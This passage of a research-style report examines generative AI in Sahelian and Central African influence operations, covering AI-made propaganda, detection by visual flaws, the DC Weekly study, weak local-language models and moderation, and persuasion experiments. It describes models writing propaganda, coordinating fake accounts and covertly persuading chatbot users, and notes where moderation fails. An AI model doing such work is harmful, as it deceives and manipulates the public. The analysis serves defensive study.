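JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate, uses generative AI least. In June 2026 its media arm, Az-Zallaqa, released AI-generated posters of fighters in combat to announce videos about the April offensive. Az-Zallaqa published them under its own name, so they are open propaganda and not an influence operation in the sense used here. JNIM may also use models to translate or draft text, which would leave no visible trace.

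Sympathisers of the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), the mainly Tuareg separatist movement that fought alongside JNIM in April, run TikTok accounts with recurring invented characters. The best known is Azzghim, a Tuareg fighter who delivers furious speeches against Africa Corps. One account with 207,000 followers only reposts and remixes his videos, and another features a teenage boy. The institute's researchers point out that the characters let the movement speak to particular audiences and, unlike real fighters, cannot be captured or interrogated.

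They describe the accounts as a network that creates an illusion of mass support. The accounts do repost one another, but so would fans of a popular character.

The most popular item in the study, with 4.7 million views, is an AI-generated video showing the recapture of Kidal, the northern town that the rebels took in April. The TikTok account @6tm_officiel published it, along with other AI-generated videos celebrating the Malian army and Africa Corps. The account operates from Bamako and has more than 436,000 followers. Sud Quotidien includes it in its discussion of the regime's propaganda but cites no payment or instruction from the government.

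Such videos may also have a commercial purpose. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (August 2024) described accounts that praised Putin and the region's military leaders, and found that two of them also promoted a marketing agency. Some of the demand is local. Monitors interviewed in Fondation Hirondelle's *AI and hostile discourses* saw ordinary users and influencers sharing pro-military AI images in public groups in Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso.

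It is also unclear how many viewers such videos deceive. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, found that Indian creators of political content often made their use of AI obvious, because they wanted to persuade rather than deceive and to avoid legal trouble. Malian viewers may likewise enjoy a heroic battle scene knowing that it is animated. That would differ from believing a false news report that the army had taken a town, and the 4.7 million views don't show how people understood the clip.

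The institute ranks Africa Corps as the most sophisticated user of the four. This is the weakest comparison in the study as Sud Quotidien reports it, because the evidence is the operation that OpenAI and Meta exposed in 2024 and the joint report on African Initiative. Those probably concern the same contractor, and neither is specifically about Mali. The ranking therefore compares TikTok accounts that the researchers examined themselves with an operation that OpenAI, Meta and VIGINUM had investigated with much better access.

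### How investigators know that a model made it

The researchers in Dakar identified AI content mainly by its flaws. In JNIM's posters, buildings and vegetation ran together, background details blurred into blotches, and the images were unnaturally smooth. In Azzghim's videos, they found pixel anomalies, odd colours, unnatural movements and inconsistent sound.

Several such flaws together are good evidence that a model made a picture or video. A single flaw is weaker evidence, since a cheap phone, heavy compression or a beauty filter can also smooth a face. A lack of flaws does not show whether an image is real. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) notes that people can often spot revealing patterns, but that realistic fakes are making this harder. Looking for flaws therefore catches careless work more readily than good work, and may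 understate how much the more skilful side uses AI.

Even specialists are often uncertain whether a video is a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact examined a 25-minute speech in which Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, appeared to attack Western media, and the experts it consulted called it "likely" a deepfake. One copy had 626,000 likes on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *Footage showing Burkina Faso leader is likely deepfake* (2025).

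*The Deepfakes Moving Africa Carry European Fingerprints*, by the Nigerian outlet HumAngle, argues that three pro-Traoré channels belong to a single network seeded from France, based partly on an AI model's comparison of their scripts. The channels' shared location is better evidence than the similar scripts, which any channel could have copied.

AI-written text is easier to identify when operators are careless. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) proved that a model had written a collection of propaganda articles by finding leaked instructions in the published text and passages repeated across documents. The best evidence comes from AI companies, when they can match a published post to a request on their own servers. That is how OpenAI could be sure about No Bell, but the method fails once an operator switches to a privately run model.

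### One site before and after

Leaked instructions also made possible the only careful measurement of how a model changed a real operation. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet. The site belonged to a wider operation that also spread false stories through media in West Africa, Turkey, India and Egypt. Most of its articles were ordinary news, which gave cover to a few invented stories, the best known being that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts.

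Until 20 September 2023, the site's staff copied stories almost word for word, mostly from RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit. From that date the wording was new, but the stories still shared their facts, quotations and pictures with articles that Fox News or Russian state media had published the same day. One of the first carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other notes revealed instructions to the model, such as to take a cynical tone about the US government and NATO. Wack and colleagues compared the site before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

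Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The researchers chose a demanding baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, and comparing output with those months would have exaggerated the effect. They could not rule out that something else, such as the staff or the budget, changed at the same time.

The size of the increase is a little surprising, because the operators had been copying and pasting articles rather than writing them, which already took almost no effort. A likelier explanation than faster writing is that they automated more of the process. Leaked notes show a model scoring candidate stories for importance, presumably to help decide which ones to publish. The model also let the operators use sources they couldn't use before, because it could translate Russian state media into English or add the slant they wanted to neutral reports.

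To measure breadth, Wack and colleagues used a statistical method that sorts words into topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each one. With 28 topics, and *p*ᵢ as the share of an article that belongs to topic *i*, they calculated the entropy of each article:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

The measure is zero when an article has a single topic and grows as the article spreads more evenly over several. The average rose from 0.29 before the change to 0.45 after it, which the researchers call almost double, though it is an increase of about 55%. Because the measure is calculated for each article separately, the rise shows that a typical article mixed more topics, not necessarily that the site covered a wider range of them.

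A separate test, in which another model scored articles for particular subjects, is easier to interpret. Between June and October 2023, the average score for mentions of guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69, and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas's attack on Israel that October could have caused these increases, but they remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of Israel and Ukraine.

They then tested whether the extra volume had made the site less credible. They drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and showed them to American adults, of whom 880 remained in the analysis. Each respondent rated their agreement with the article's main claim and the website's credibility on scales from one to five. Reading an article from either period raised agreement well above the baseline. The copied articles raised it slightly more than the AI-written ones, but the difference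 was not statistically significant. Perceived credibility was almost identical (a difference of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, *p* = 0.51).

The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a 2023 model could rewrite English-language propaganda without making it noticeably worse, at least for American readers. Professionals at RT and elsewhere wrote the comparison articles, so the standard was respectable. Wack and colleagues did not test French articles or African readers, and they gave respondents the articles to read, whereas a real site has to attract visitors first.

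Much larger networks have since adopted the method. CopyCop, a Russian operation that targets Western democracies, uses versions of Meta's Llama 3 hosted on its own machines to run more than 300 fake news sites, according to the OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025).

### How far up the ladder the cases reach

| Case | What models supplied | Closest level | Evidence that a model was involved |
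|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso presenters, 2023 | Faces and voices | AI-assisted content | Synthesia acknowledged the videos |
| Stop News and African Initiative's subcontractor | Scripts, translations, articles, images, a newsreader | AI-assisted content | OpenAI's records and VIGINUM's investigation |
| No Bell | Posts, commentaries, branding for pages | AI-assisted content, partly for one invented scholar | OpenAI's records |
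| The Company's accounts in Bangui | Translations and press summaries | AI-assisted content | OpenAI's records |
| DC Weekly | Rewritten articles and scores for choosing them | AI-assisted content, partly automated | Leaked instructions |
| @6tm_officiel | Videos | AI-assisted content | Visible or audible flaws |
| Azzghim and related accounts | Characters | Synthetic personas, if the accounts are coordinated | Visible and audible flaws |
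| For-hire network run from Israel | Comments by automated accounts | Synthetic personas, with some automation | Meta's investigation |

Most of the cases are at the lowest level. This is partly because the reporting comes from AI companies, which see requests for text more clearly than what happens to the text afterwards. The tasks are also ordinary. All Eyes on Wagner notes, in discussing the Company's subscriptions, that a request for a media summary or a translation would not normally trigger a safeguard.

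Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the last network in the table, an Israel-based operation that probably worked for several clients. It targeted audiences in eight countries, including Togo, Gabon and Angola. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Software connected to an AI service wrote comments that fitted the posts they answered, and fake accounts published them to make the network's main accounts look popular. This process was more automated than anything in the Sahelian cases, but Meta does not describe accounts that learned from readers' reactions, chose new targets or altered the plan, as an adaptive campaign would.

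All Eyes on Wagner mentions another borderline case, in which Anthropic found Claude involved in the activity and coordination of around a hundred social media accounts. Using a model to help coordinate accounts is closer to an adaptive campaign than using it only to write for them, but it falls well short of having agents divide up the work and run the campaign with little supervision.

Meta identified generative AI in every influence network in the same report, including Russian-linked ones that targeted Mali, Burkina Faso, Chad and the Central African Republic. The uses ranged from a single profile picture to automated production of text and video, so the presence of AI is weak evidence of a network's sophistication. Sophisticated use did not guarantee an audience. The International Burke Institute, the invented think tank whose operators OpenAI had banned, had some of the most elaborate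 personas. Its fictitious analysts had matching AI-generated photographs, biographies and videos, but only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook pages.

Investigators have documented AI-assisted content many times and synthetic personas in a few cases. There are at most partial precedents for adaptive campaigns, and nobody has documented a swarm that revises its own goals. Meta has not yet seen threat actors use agents extensively at scale, and Schroeder and colleagues find no clear evidence that autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale.

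The record could easily miss a well-run swarm on private hardware, because it would be designed to look like a crowd of ordinary people. Even so, Schroeder and colleagues expect hybrid operations to come first, with models providing volume and variation while people provide judgement and credibility.

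## Local languages: what models can write and what moderators can read

Most of the AI-generated content that investigators have found in the Sahel and Central Africa is in French or English. Many people in the region mainly speak other languages: Sango in the Central African Republic, Bambara in Mali, Mooré in Burkina Faso, Hausa and Zarma in Niger, Tamasheq among the Tuareg, and Fulfulde among Fulani communities across the Sahel. Generative models handle some of these languages poorly, which may shield their speakers from machine-written propaganda. But platforms moderate content with similar software, which also handles these languages poorly.

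### Why little text makes a weak model

The web holds little text in most African languages for models to learn from. Azime, Alabi and colleagues examined FineWeb2, a collection of more than four billion non-English web documents that developers use to train multilingual models, in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026). French accounts for 332 million of the documents, or 7%. All African languages together account for less than 0.5%, and Moroccan Arabic has by far the most documents among them.

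The available recordings in local languages are often religious. *DONDO* (2026) presents speech-recognition models for 27 language varieties, trained mostly on readings of religious texts because these exist in many languages and come with careful transcripts. The paper warns that the vocabulary and style of these readings differ from conversation. They also include few arguments about events such as a coup or a fuel blockade.

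Models also cut these languages into smaller pieces. A model reads text as tokens, units from a fixed list that its developer compiles from frequent letter sequences in a large, mostly English sample. A common English word is usually one token, while a Bambara word that rarely appears in the sample breaks into several. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that GPT-5 uses 1.22 tokens per word for English, 1.64 for Hausa, 2.41 for Bambara, and 10.86 for text in N'Ko, a West African script that some people use to write Bambara.

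Somide is concerned with businesses, whose bills rise with the number of tokens, but the extra cost hardly matters to a propagandist. At the price Somide used for GPT-5's output, $10 per million tokens, a thousand words cost about 1.2 cents in English and 2.4 cents in Bambara. The extra cost wouldn't stop a platform either, since reading a million 30-word posts a day would cost about $90 in English and $180 in Bambara. Quality is the more serious problem, because earlier research that Somide cites links splitting words into many tokens to weaker performance.

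Finally, there are few tests, so developers often can't tell whether a model is improving. Azime and colleagues sorted African languages by how ready they are for AI safety tests. They rated Hausa "fully ready", but Bambara, Mooré, Sango, Tamasheq and Nigerian Fulfulde only "emerging". Zarma is in the lowest group because it isn't included in FLORES-200, a standard set of sentences translated into about 200 languages. The ranking also depends on the number of speakers and national AI policies, so it isn't purely a measure of what models can do.

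### Text

Models translate out of African languages better than into them. *mSTEB* (Beyene, Verma and colleagues, 2025) scored translations from 0 to 100 by how closely their character and word sequences matched a human version. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 46.2 from African languages into English and 32.0 in the other direction. For western, northern and southern European languages, it averaged 66.2 and 56.9. Scores in the two directions aren't strictly comparable, because translations of the same quality can score differently in different target languages, but the gap is wider for the African languages, at 14.2 points compared with 9.3.

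*The Serendipity of Claude AI* (Dembele, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) tested how well Anthropic's Claude translated a story from French into Mali's 13 national languages. Experts from two Malian government bodies judged the accuracy of the Bambara version good or excellent and the Fulfulde version very good, but both groups called the Tamasheq version unusable. An automatic measure had scored the Bambara at 65 and the Fulfulde at 25, although the experts rated both at least good. Automatic scores are also weak guides to the quality of Hausa translations, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026).

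The choice of model can matter more than the language. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Bambara texts averaged 6.08 out of 7 for readability and naturalness, and raters found a notable error in 21% of them. GPT-4o's averaged 3.72, with notable errors in 87%. In Hausa, GPT-4o scored higher, at 5.67 to Claude's 5.14. An operator who tried only GPT-4o could easily conclude that AI can't write Bambara.

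Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably better, but progress is uneven. *M-GATE* (2026) scores recent models from 0 to 1 on difficult translations in low-resource languages. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the score for Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, rose from 0.58 to 0.77, while the score for Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, went from 0.68 to 0.67. The low-resource languages it tests include none from the Sahel or the Central African Republic.

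None of these studies rates Sango, Mooré or Zarma separately, although FLORES-200 includes the first two. Zarma's nearest rated relative is Songhay, for which the Malian experts found the output fairly accurate but not fluent. *NSL-MT* (2025), one of the few studies to work on Zarma itself, lists possible grammatical errors, including a plural formed with a French *-s* instead of the Zarma *-ey*.

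### Speech

Speech matters more than text where many adults can't read. For *The Thiomi Dataset* (2026), five native speakers of each language rated 50 synthetic utterances. The Swahili voice averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the Fulani (Fulfulde) voice 3.58, which the researchers class as acceptable with noticeable flaws. The Fulani result may not hold for every variety of the language. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), Meta's speech-recognition project, lists at least six, with different amounts of data for each.

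Larger commercial systems do better. In *NaijaS2ST* (2026), bilingual raters scored spoken translation between English and several Nigerian languages. A combination of two Gemini models averaged more than 88 out of 100, compared with 65 to 77 for a pipeline of older specialised models.

Software is worse at recognising these languages than at speaking them. Diallo, Diarra and colleagues (2026), in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?*, tested 37 models on an hour of studio recording in which one man reads Mali's constitution. They measured the word error rate,

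WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the words that the model substitutes, deletes and inserts, and *N* is the number of words actually spoken. The best model scored 46.76%, while systems for well-resourced languages typically score 5% to 15%. All five versions of OpenAI's Whisper scored above 100%, which is possible because a model can insert words that nobody said. One wrote part of the Bambara reading in Arabic script.

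The 47% word error rate exaggerates how much meaning is lost. Bambara has many compound words, and a model that splits one in two makes two word errors while getting nearly every letter right. The best character error rate was 13%. But the recording was much clearer than a voice message from a market in Bamako would be, and it contained none of the French that Bambara speakers mix into conversation. Diallo and colleagues' ranking includes no Gemini model, though Gemini beat a leading specialised system in Beyene and colleagues' speech tests.

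### Who reads the posts

Platforms publish little about their moderators' languages. Sama, Meta's main contractor in Nairobi, cut more than 200 moderation jobs in January 2023, and Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers* lists Hausa among the languages most affected. Madung's *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* reports that moderators of 14 African languages, working for contractors to Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and ChatGPT, met in Nairobi later that year to form a union. None of these accounts mentions Sango, Zarma, Mooré or Tamasheq.

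Even a count of moderators by language would overstate capacity. CDT (2024), a digital rights organisation, found that Meta required its Kiswahili moderators to also review English posts from outside Africa. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) retells the account of Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated for TikTok in Kenya and had to judge videos in languages such as Kikuyu and Dinka. Tsegay usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had reported it. This works badly against influence operations, whose videos may look ordinary, and it helps anyone who organises a wave of reports against a critic.

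TikTok declined to say which African languages its automated tools cover. Chamisa's headline figure of fewer than 20 is hard to support from the article, because the study it cites covers general language models, not moderation systems. Chamisa also has a commercial interest in the gap, having founded a company that builds moderation software for African languages. But others describe the same weakness. A former journalist at the news agency AFP wrote in Poynter (2025) that the agency's team had pressed Meta for more than three years to improve its flagging of falsehoods in African languages, without real progress.

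Researchers have started to build better classifiers. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, presents one that detects toxic language in 1,600 languages. Across 30 varied languages, it rated a randomly chosen toxic sentence above a harmless one 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it would probably miss a polite, false report that the army has retaken a town, because the report isn't toxic. *Who Wrote This?* (2025) found no reliable detector of machine-written Hausa and set out to build one. The training data came from seven Hausa news outlets and from Gemini, so the detector may not work on Facebook comments or on text from other models.

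### The double asymmetry

Schroeder and colleagues argue that scarce data creates a "double asymmetry", because it weakens both automated propaganda and the defences against it. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Models write badly in languages with little training text.
2. Bad writing hinders an operation, because mistakes expose its personas as fake.
3. The same scarcity makes automated moderation and detection worse.
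4. Platforms don't make up the difference with people who know the language.

They conclude that a small language does not simply protect its speakers, since attackers can also switch languages, use images or work with local people. The evidence on automated tools and moderators supports the premises about defence fairly well, although much of what is known about moderators comes from East Africa. The case that scarcity hinders propagandists is weaker, because Claude's Bambara was already good in 2025, and the clumsy presenter videos from Burkina Faso suggest that mistakes don't always expose a fake.

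These premises also leave out that an operator can choose the language it writes in, while a moderator has to deal with whatever languages people post in. Three cases show how much difference this makes.

When a radio presenter reads a French text aloud or puts it into Sango on air, the model has to write only French, which it does well. Weak language technology for Sango therefore hinders only the defender. Platform moderators never see the broadcast, and monitoring it automatically would require software that transcribes Sango reliably. The potential audience is large. Only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used news source across 38 countries in a recent Afrobarometer survey, as Schroeder and colleagues report. But the model contributes little, because a sponsor that pays a station, as the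 Company's files suggest it paid Lengo Sengo, could already get its message into Sango without a model.

To produce a dubbed voice message, a model has to translate the script into the local language and then speak it, and a mistake at either step reaches the listener. On the evidence above, an operator could probably produce a convincing message in a major Nigerian language and a passable one in Fulfulde, but not in Tamasheq. Poor phone audio might hide some flaws. Encryption prevents WhatsApp from accessing the content of messages in any language, so better transcription would help only with copies on public platforms.

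The protection mostly disappears when a local speaker corrects the text. If one Bambara draft in five contains a notable error, the corrector has little to do, and even a much worse model may save some typing. Platforms can hire Bambara speakers too, but their staff have to cover everyone's posts, while the operator's corrector handles only the operator's own. Unlike software, though, local hires can expose their employers, as Ephrem Yalike did.

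### Which side gains first

On the technology alone, better models should help defenders first, because moderators mainly need to understand posts, and models learn to understand a language before they can write it. Alastruey and colleagues found that many existing models could understand poorly supported languages but often failed to write them. Their own system doubled the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well", from about 200 to more than 400, and its small versions matched a general model many times their size. A French-speaking moderator with such a tool could get the gist of posts in languages that nobody on the team speaks.

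*AfriScience-MT* (2026), a translation test on scientific texts, shows a similar pattern for Yoruba, a Nigerian language. Between Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 3.1, the score for translation into English rose from 46.0 to 55.7, while the score for translation from English rose only from 18.9 to 20.0. For Hausa, the two directions improved by similar amounts, and Gemini 3.1 scored 65.6 into English and 62.0 from English, so defenders now have little advantage in that language.

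Operators can use a new model on the day it comes out, and they can tolerate mistakes that moderators can't. Suppose that one Bambara post in a thousand belongs to an operation, and that a classifier catches 80% of those posts while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 posts, it would flag 80 from the operation and 4,995 from ordinary users, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. These rates are assumptions, but when operation posts are this rare, even a much better classifier would flag mostly ordinary posts, and someone who reads Bambara would still have to sort them.

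Access can also favour operators. Claude wasn't available in Mali, so Dembele and colleagues had to get around a block to test it, while the Company's coordinator for the Central African Republic had a paid subscription in 2026. Meta is an exception because it owns both a platform and the new translation tools, but it is unclear whether Facebook's moderators use them.

Operators will therefore probably benefit first in Hausa and Bambara, where models already write usable text and platforms have been slow to improve. They could lose that advantage quickly if platforms routinely translated local-language posts for moderators, since this doesn't require models that write the language well. In Tamasheq, operators and platforms probably still depend on people who speak it.

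## Whether more output reaches and persuades more people

An operator who uses a model to write posts in Hausa or Bambara still needs people to see them, and those who do may not change their minds. Reach and persuasion need separate evidence, because millions of people can watch a video without believing it, while a long conversation can change the mind of its only participant.

### Seven posts from one prompt

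A case that OpenAI named "Fish Food" shows how widely the audience for similar AI-written posts can vary. In February 2026 the company reported that it had banned a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar ("fisherman" in Russian), and that at least some of them were probably in Russia. Rybar is a pro-war military blog whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* identifies Mikhail Zvinchuk, a former press officer at the Russian defence ministry, as one of Rybar's two founders and cites independent Russian media reports that Yevgeny Prigozhin helped to finance the blog.

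The users generally wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for text in several languages, including Russian, English and Spanish. Some of the text appeared on Rybar's own accounts, and some appeared as short English comments on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. In two cases, one Telegram account quoted another and ChatGPT had written both posts, so they looked like a conversation between two people. OpenAI couldn't tell how the comments got from ChatGPT to these accounts, which also seem to have posted material that its models had not written.

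A user once asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views, on an account with over 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. The difference in followers accounts for most of the gap, but the larger account also drew more views per follower, about 0.25 compared with 0.07.

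OpenAI concludes that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more than the use of AI. That is likely, but six posts are too few to establish it. OpenAI published figures only for the two extremes, which exaggerate the typical difference between posts. The six texts were also different, so one may have been better than the others. Some followers may not be real people, and a post's views can include people who don't follow the account. The batch contains no human-written posts from the same accounts, so it can't show whether AI text attracts more or fewer readers than the accounts' usual material.

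At 57 views a post, a small account would need about 2,600 posts to collect 150,000 views. A model could write those in an afternoon, but largely the same few hundred people would see them, and some might stop following the account. Posting more reaches new people only if the posts appear where those people already read. The French-linked operators of 2020 had the same problem with posts written by people.

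The African part of the case never got beyond plans, as far as OpenAI could see. The main user asked ChatGPT to translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. They included running X and Telegram accounts, a bilingual "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media and a network of amplifiers. The user also asked for help editing a proposal for what looked like an election interference team, with local agents and large events. Other prompts dealt with a campaign about the Democratic Republic of Congo, the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and options for Madagascar, including inflaming protests. The most ambitious project would have cost up to $600,000 a year.

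That is about $50,000 a month, or 7% of what the Company was budgeting in 2024. The proposals show that somebody at Rybar thought there was a market for them, but not that anyone bought. OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals, and no mainstream news outlets repeating the operation's content. It still rated the operation at the top of Category Three on the Breakout Scale because the posts spread widely on social media. Much of that spread came from accounts that already had tens of thousands of followers, and OpenAI gives no figure for viewers in Africa.

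### Who is online, and who passes messages on

Most people in the countries that interest Rybar's salesmen would not see a post on X. According to ITU (2026), the UN agency for digital technologies, 32% of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 93% in high-income ones. The low-income group includes Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Chad and the Central African Republic. The average mobile broadband subscription in low-income countries uses 3.4 gigabytes a month, compared with 20 in high-income ones, and this lower data use limits how many videos people can watch. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data package costs 6.1% of average income, about five times the global median.

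Capital cities are very different. In the eight covered by the media survey Africascope, including Bamako and Ouagadougou, Adweknow reports that 96% of people have a social network account and 92% use WhatsApp. In Mali, 76% are on TikTok and only 52% on Facebook. Many of the follower counts in takedown reports come from Facebook, so they could easily miss a large part of an operation's audience in Bamako. The AI-generated video of the recapture of Kidal, which had 4.7 million views, was on TikTok.

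People in the countryside mostly get their news from broadcasters. Afrobarometer's *How Africans get their news is changing* reports surveys in 38 countries in 2024 and 2025, in which 59% of people got news from the radio at least a few times a week, 53% from television, 50% from social media and 13% from newspapers. Radio is also the most accessible source for women, rural people, the poor and those with little schooling, though its audience has fallen by ten percentage points in a decade in the 28 countries with comparable surveys. The social media figure isn't directly comparable with the 36% of people in Africa who were online in 2025, according to ITU (2025), because Afrobarometer interviews adults, while ITU's figure includes children, and the two cover different sets of countries.

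Schroeder and colleagues argue that low connectivity may concentrate the harm instead of limiting it. The people who are online include many of those who set the agenda, such as journalists, civil servants, politicians, teachers and religious leaders. The argument draws on Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld's 1955 theory of the "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from the media to well-informed people and then to their acquaintances. A radio presenter in Bamako might see a claim in a WhatsApp group and mention it on air. Listeners would then hear it from a voice they know, without the odd account name or stilted wording that could have made them suspicious. Most of them would not see a later correction on Facebook.

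Radio stations are easy to reach through social media because they use it themselves. Most newspapers, radio stations and television channels now run websites or social media accounts (Conroy-Krutz, Amewunou and Amakoh, 2026). Journalists who use social media to judge the public mood could also mistake a few hundred fake commenters for a national movement.

This is a reasonable account of how a small online audience could matter, but it is mainly theoretical. People who pass messages on can also stop them, as when an editor ignores a rumour or an imam contradicts it. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that offline institutions and personal trust limit what an online campaign can do. The argument also gives operators less reason to value volume than it may seem to, because one good post in a group that fifty journalists in Niamey read would do more to reach them than ten thousand posts elsewhere.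 Volume would help mainly in faking a crowd.

An operation also has to compete for attention with everything else online. The military governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have suspended the French broadcasters RFI and France 24, but people there still watch their videos. Adweknow's *France 24, leading international news channel*, which reads like the broadcasters' own publicity, reports 3.5 million views a month for France 24 on YouTube in the three countries. RFI's Hausa videos had 5.2 million a month on Facebook, up 150% on 2024. By comparison, Stop News's AI-generated newsreader drew about 255,000 YouTube views from 50 videos.

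### What the experiments found

The strongest evidence that AI can change minds comes from conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 fluent English speakers recruited online. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

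Compared with the control group, the AI moved people about 13 points towards its side. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and prepared for them. Professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, and ordinary members of the public 4.7. In the fourth experiment, each participant received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and the professional fundraisers raised it by 7.

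The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. It averaged 294 words a reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers held it to short replies and human typing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Most social media comments are also short, so an AI-written comment is probably no more persuasive than one by a skilled propagandist, though it is much cheaper. Models could add most in long private chats, because until now an operator needed a person at the keyboard for each one.

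The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell when their partner was inventing things. But when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

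Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during people's everyday use of a chatbot. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, but one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

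Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 0.034 shift is only just statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 1-point shift is not.

Part of the explanation is that the covert message often didn't arrive. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks only a third of users had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economics story to each user's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. The effect on those who did can be estimated by dividing the average effect by the extra share of people whom the chatbot reached with its argument:

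0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

That is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure is only part of the reason. The covert mentions were also brief, at a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open chat. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. Users were slightly more likely than the control group to say the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

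The tenfold difference between covert and open persuasion is probably an overestimate, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. If that effect faded to about 15% of its initial size, as the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study did, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05. The covert effect might fade too, but most of the exposure behind it happened days or weeks before the final survey.

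A propaganda post in a Facebook feed is more like the covert mentions than the open conversation. It is short, the reader didn't ask for it, and it appears among messages about other things. The comparison isn't exact, because a post can include a shocking picture and seem to come from a neighbour.

### Why the results may not carry over

The effects could be smaller in Mali or Niger. Both experiments took place in countries where nearly everyone is online, and in a language that models write well. The most persuasive approach required people to read long, fact-filled replies for a quarter of an hour. Many adults in the Sahel can't read, and for some who can, the data would be expensive. A voice version would need good speech software in the right language.

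But the effects could also be larger. A Malian in a town under blockade may have only a radio and a phone with little credit, and so be unable to check a false claim about a policy against a dozen news sources, as a Briton could. Where newsrooms are weak and governments punish criticism, people may hear only one side for months. People may also trust a message more when it comes from someone who seems to share their language and religion. Neither experiment tested whether these conditions make messages more persuasive.

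The researchers measured views on policies, where a 1-point shift could decide a close election. Operations in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger also have a different aim. These countries are under military rule, so an operation there more often needs people to attend a rally, stop listening to a banned station or accept a decision the junta has already made. Many of the people it targets already agree. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already leaned towards the proposal, perhaps partly because their views had less room to shift.

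A campaign's reach limits its effect on a whole population. The average change in opinion across a country is the share of people the campaign reaches multiplied by the average change among them. Suppose that 32% of people are online and a campaign reaches a quarter of them, or 8% of the population. The covert chatbot's 1-point shift works out at about 2 points among the people it reached, and an effect of that size would move national opinion by 0.16 points. If everyone reached instead had a conversation as effective as the openly persuasive one, national opinion would move by 1.7 points, at least for a short time. These figures are illustrative and leave out people who hear the message second-hand. If radio carried the message to 40% of the population, the weaker effect would move national opinion by 0.8 points.

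### What opinion surveys show

Approval of Russia rose sharply in the countries where Russian-linked campaigns were most active, according to a comparison of Gallup polls of about 1,000 people per country in *Shifting alliances in West Africa* (Terren, Van Aelst and Van Damme, 2025).

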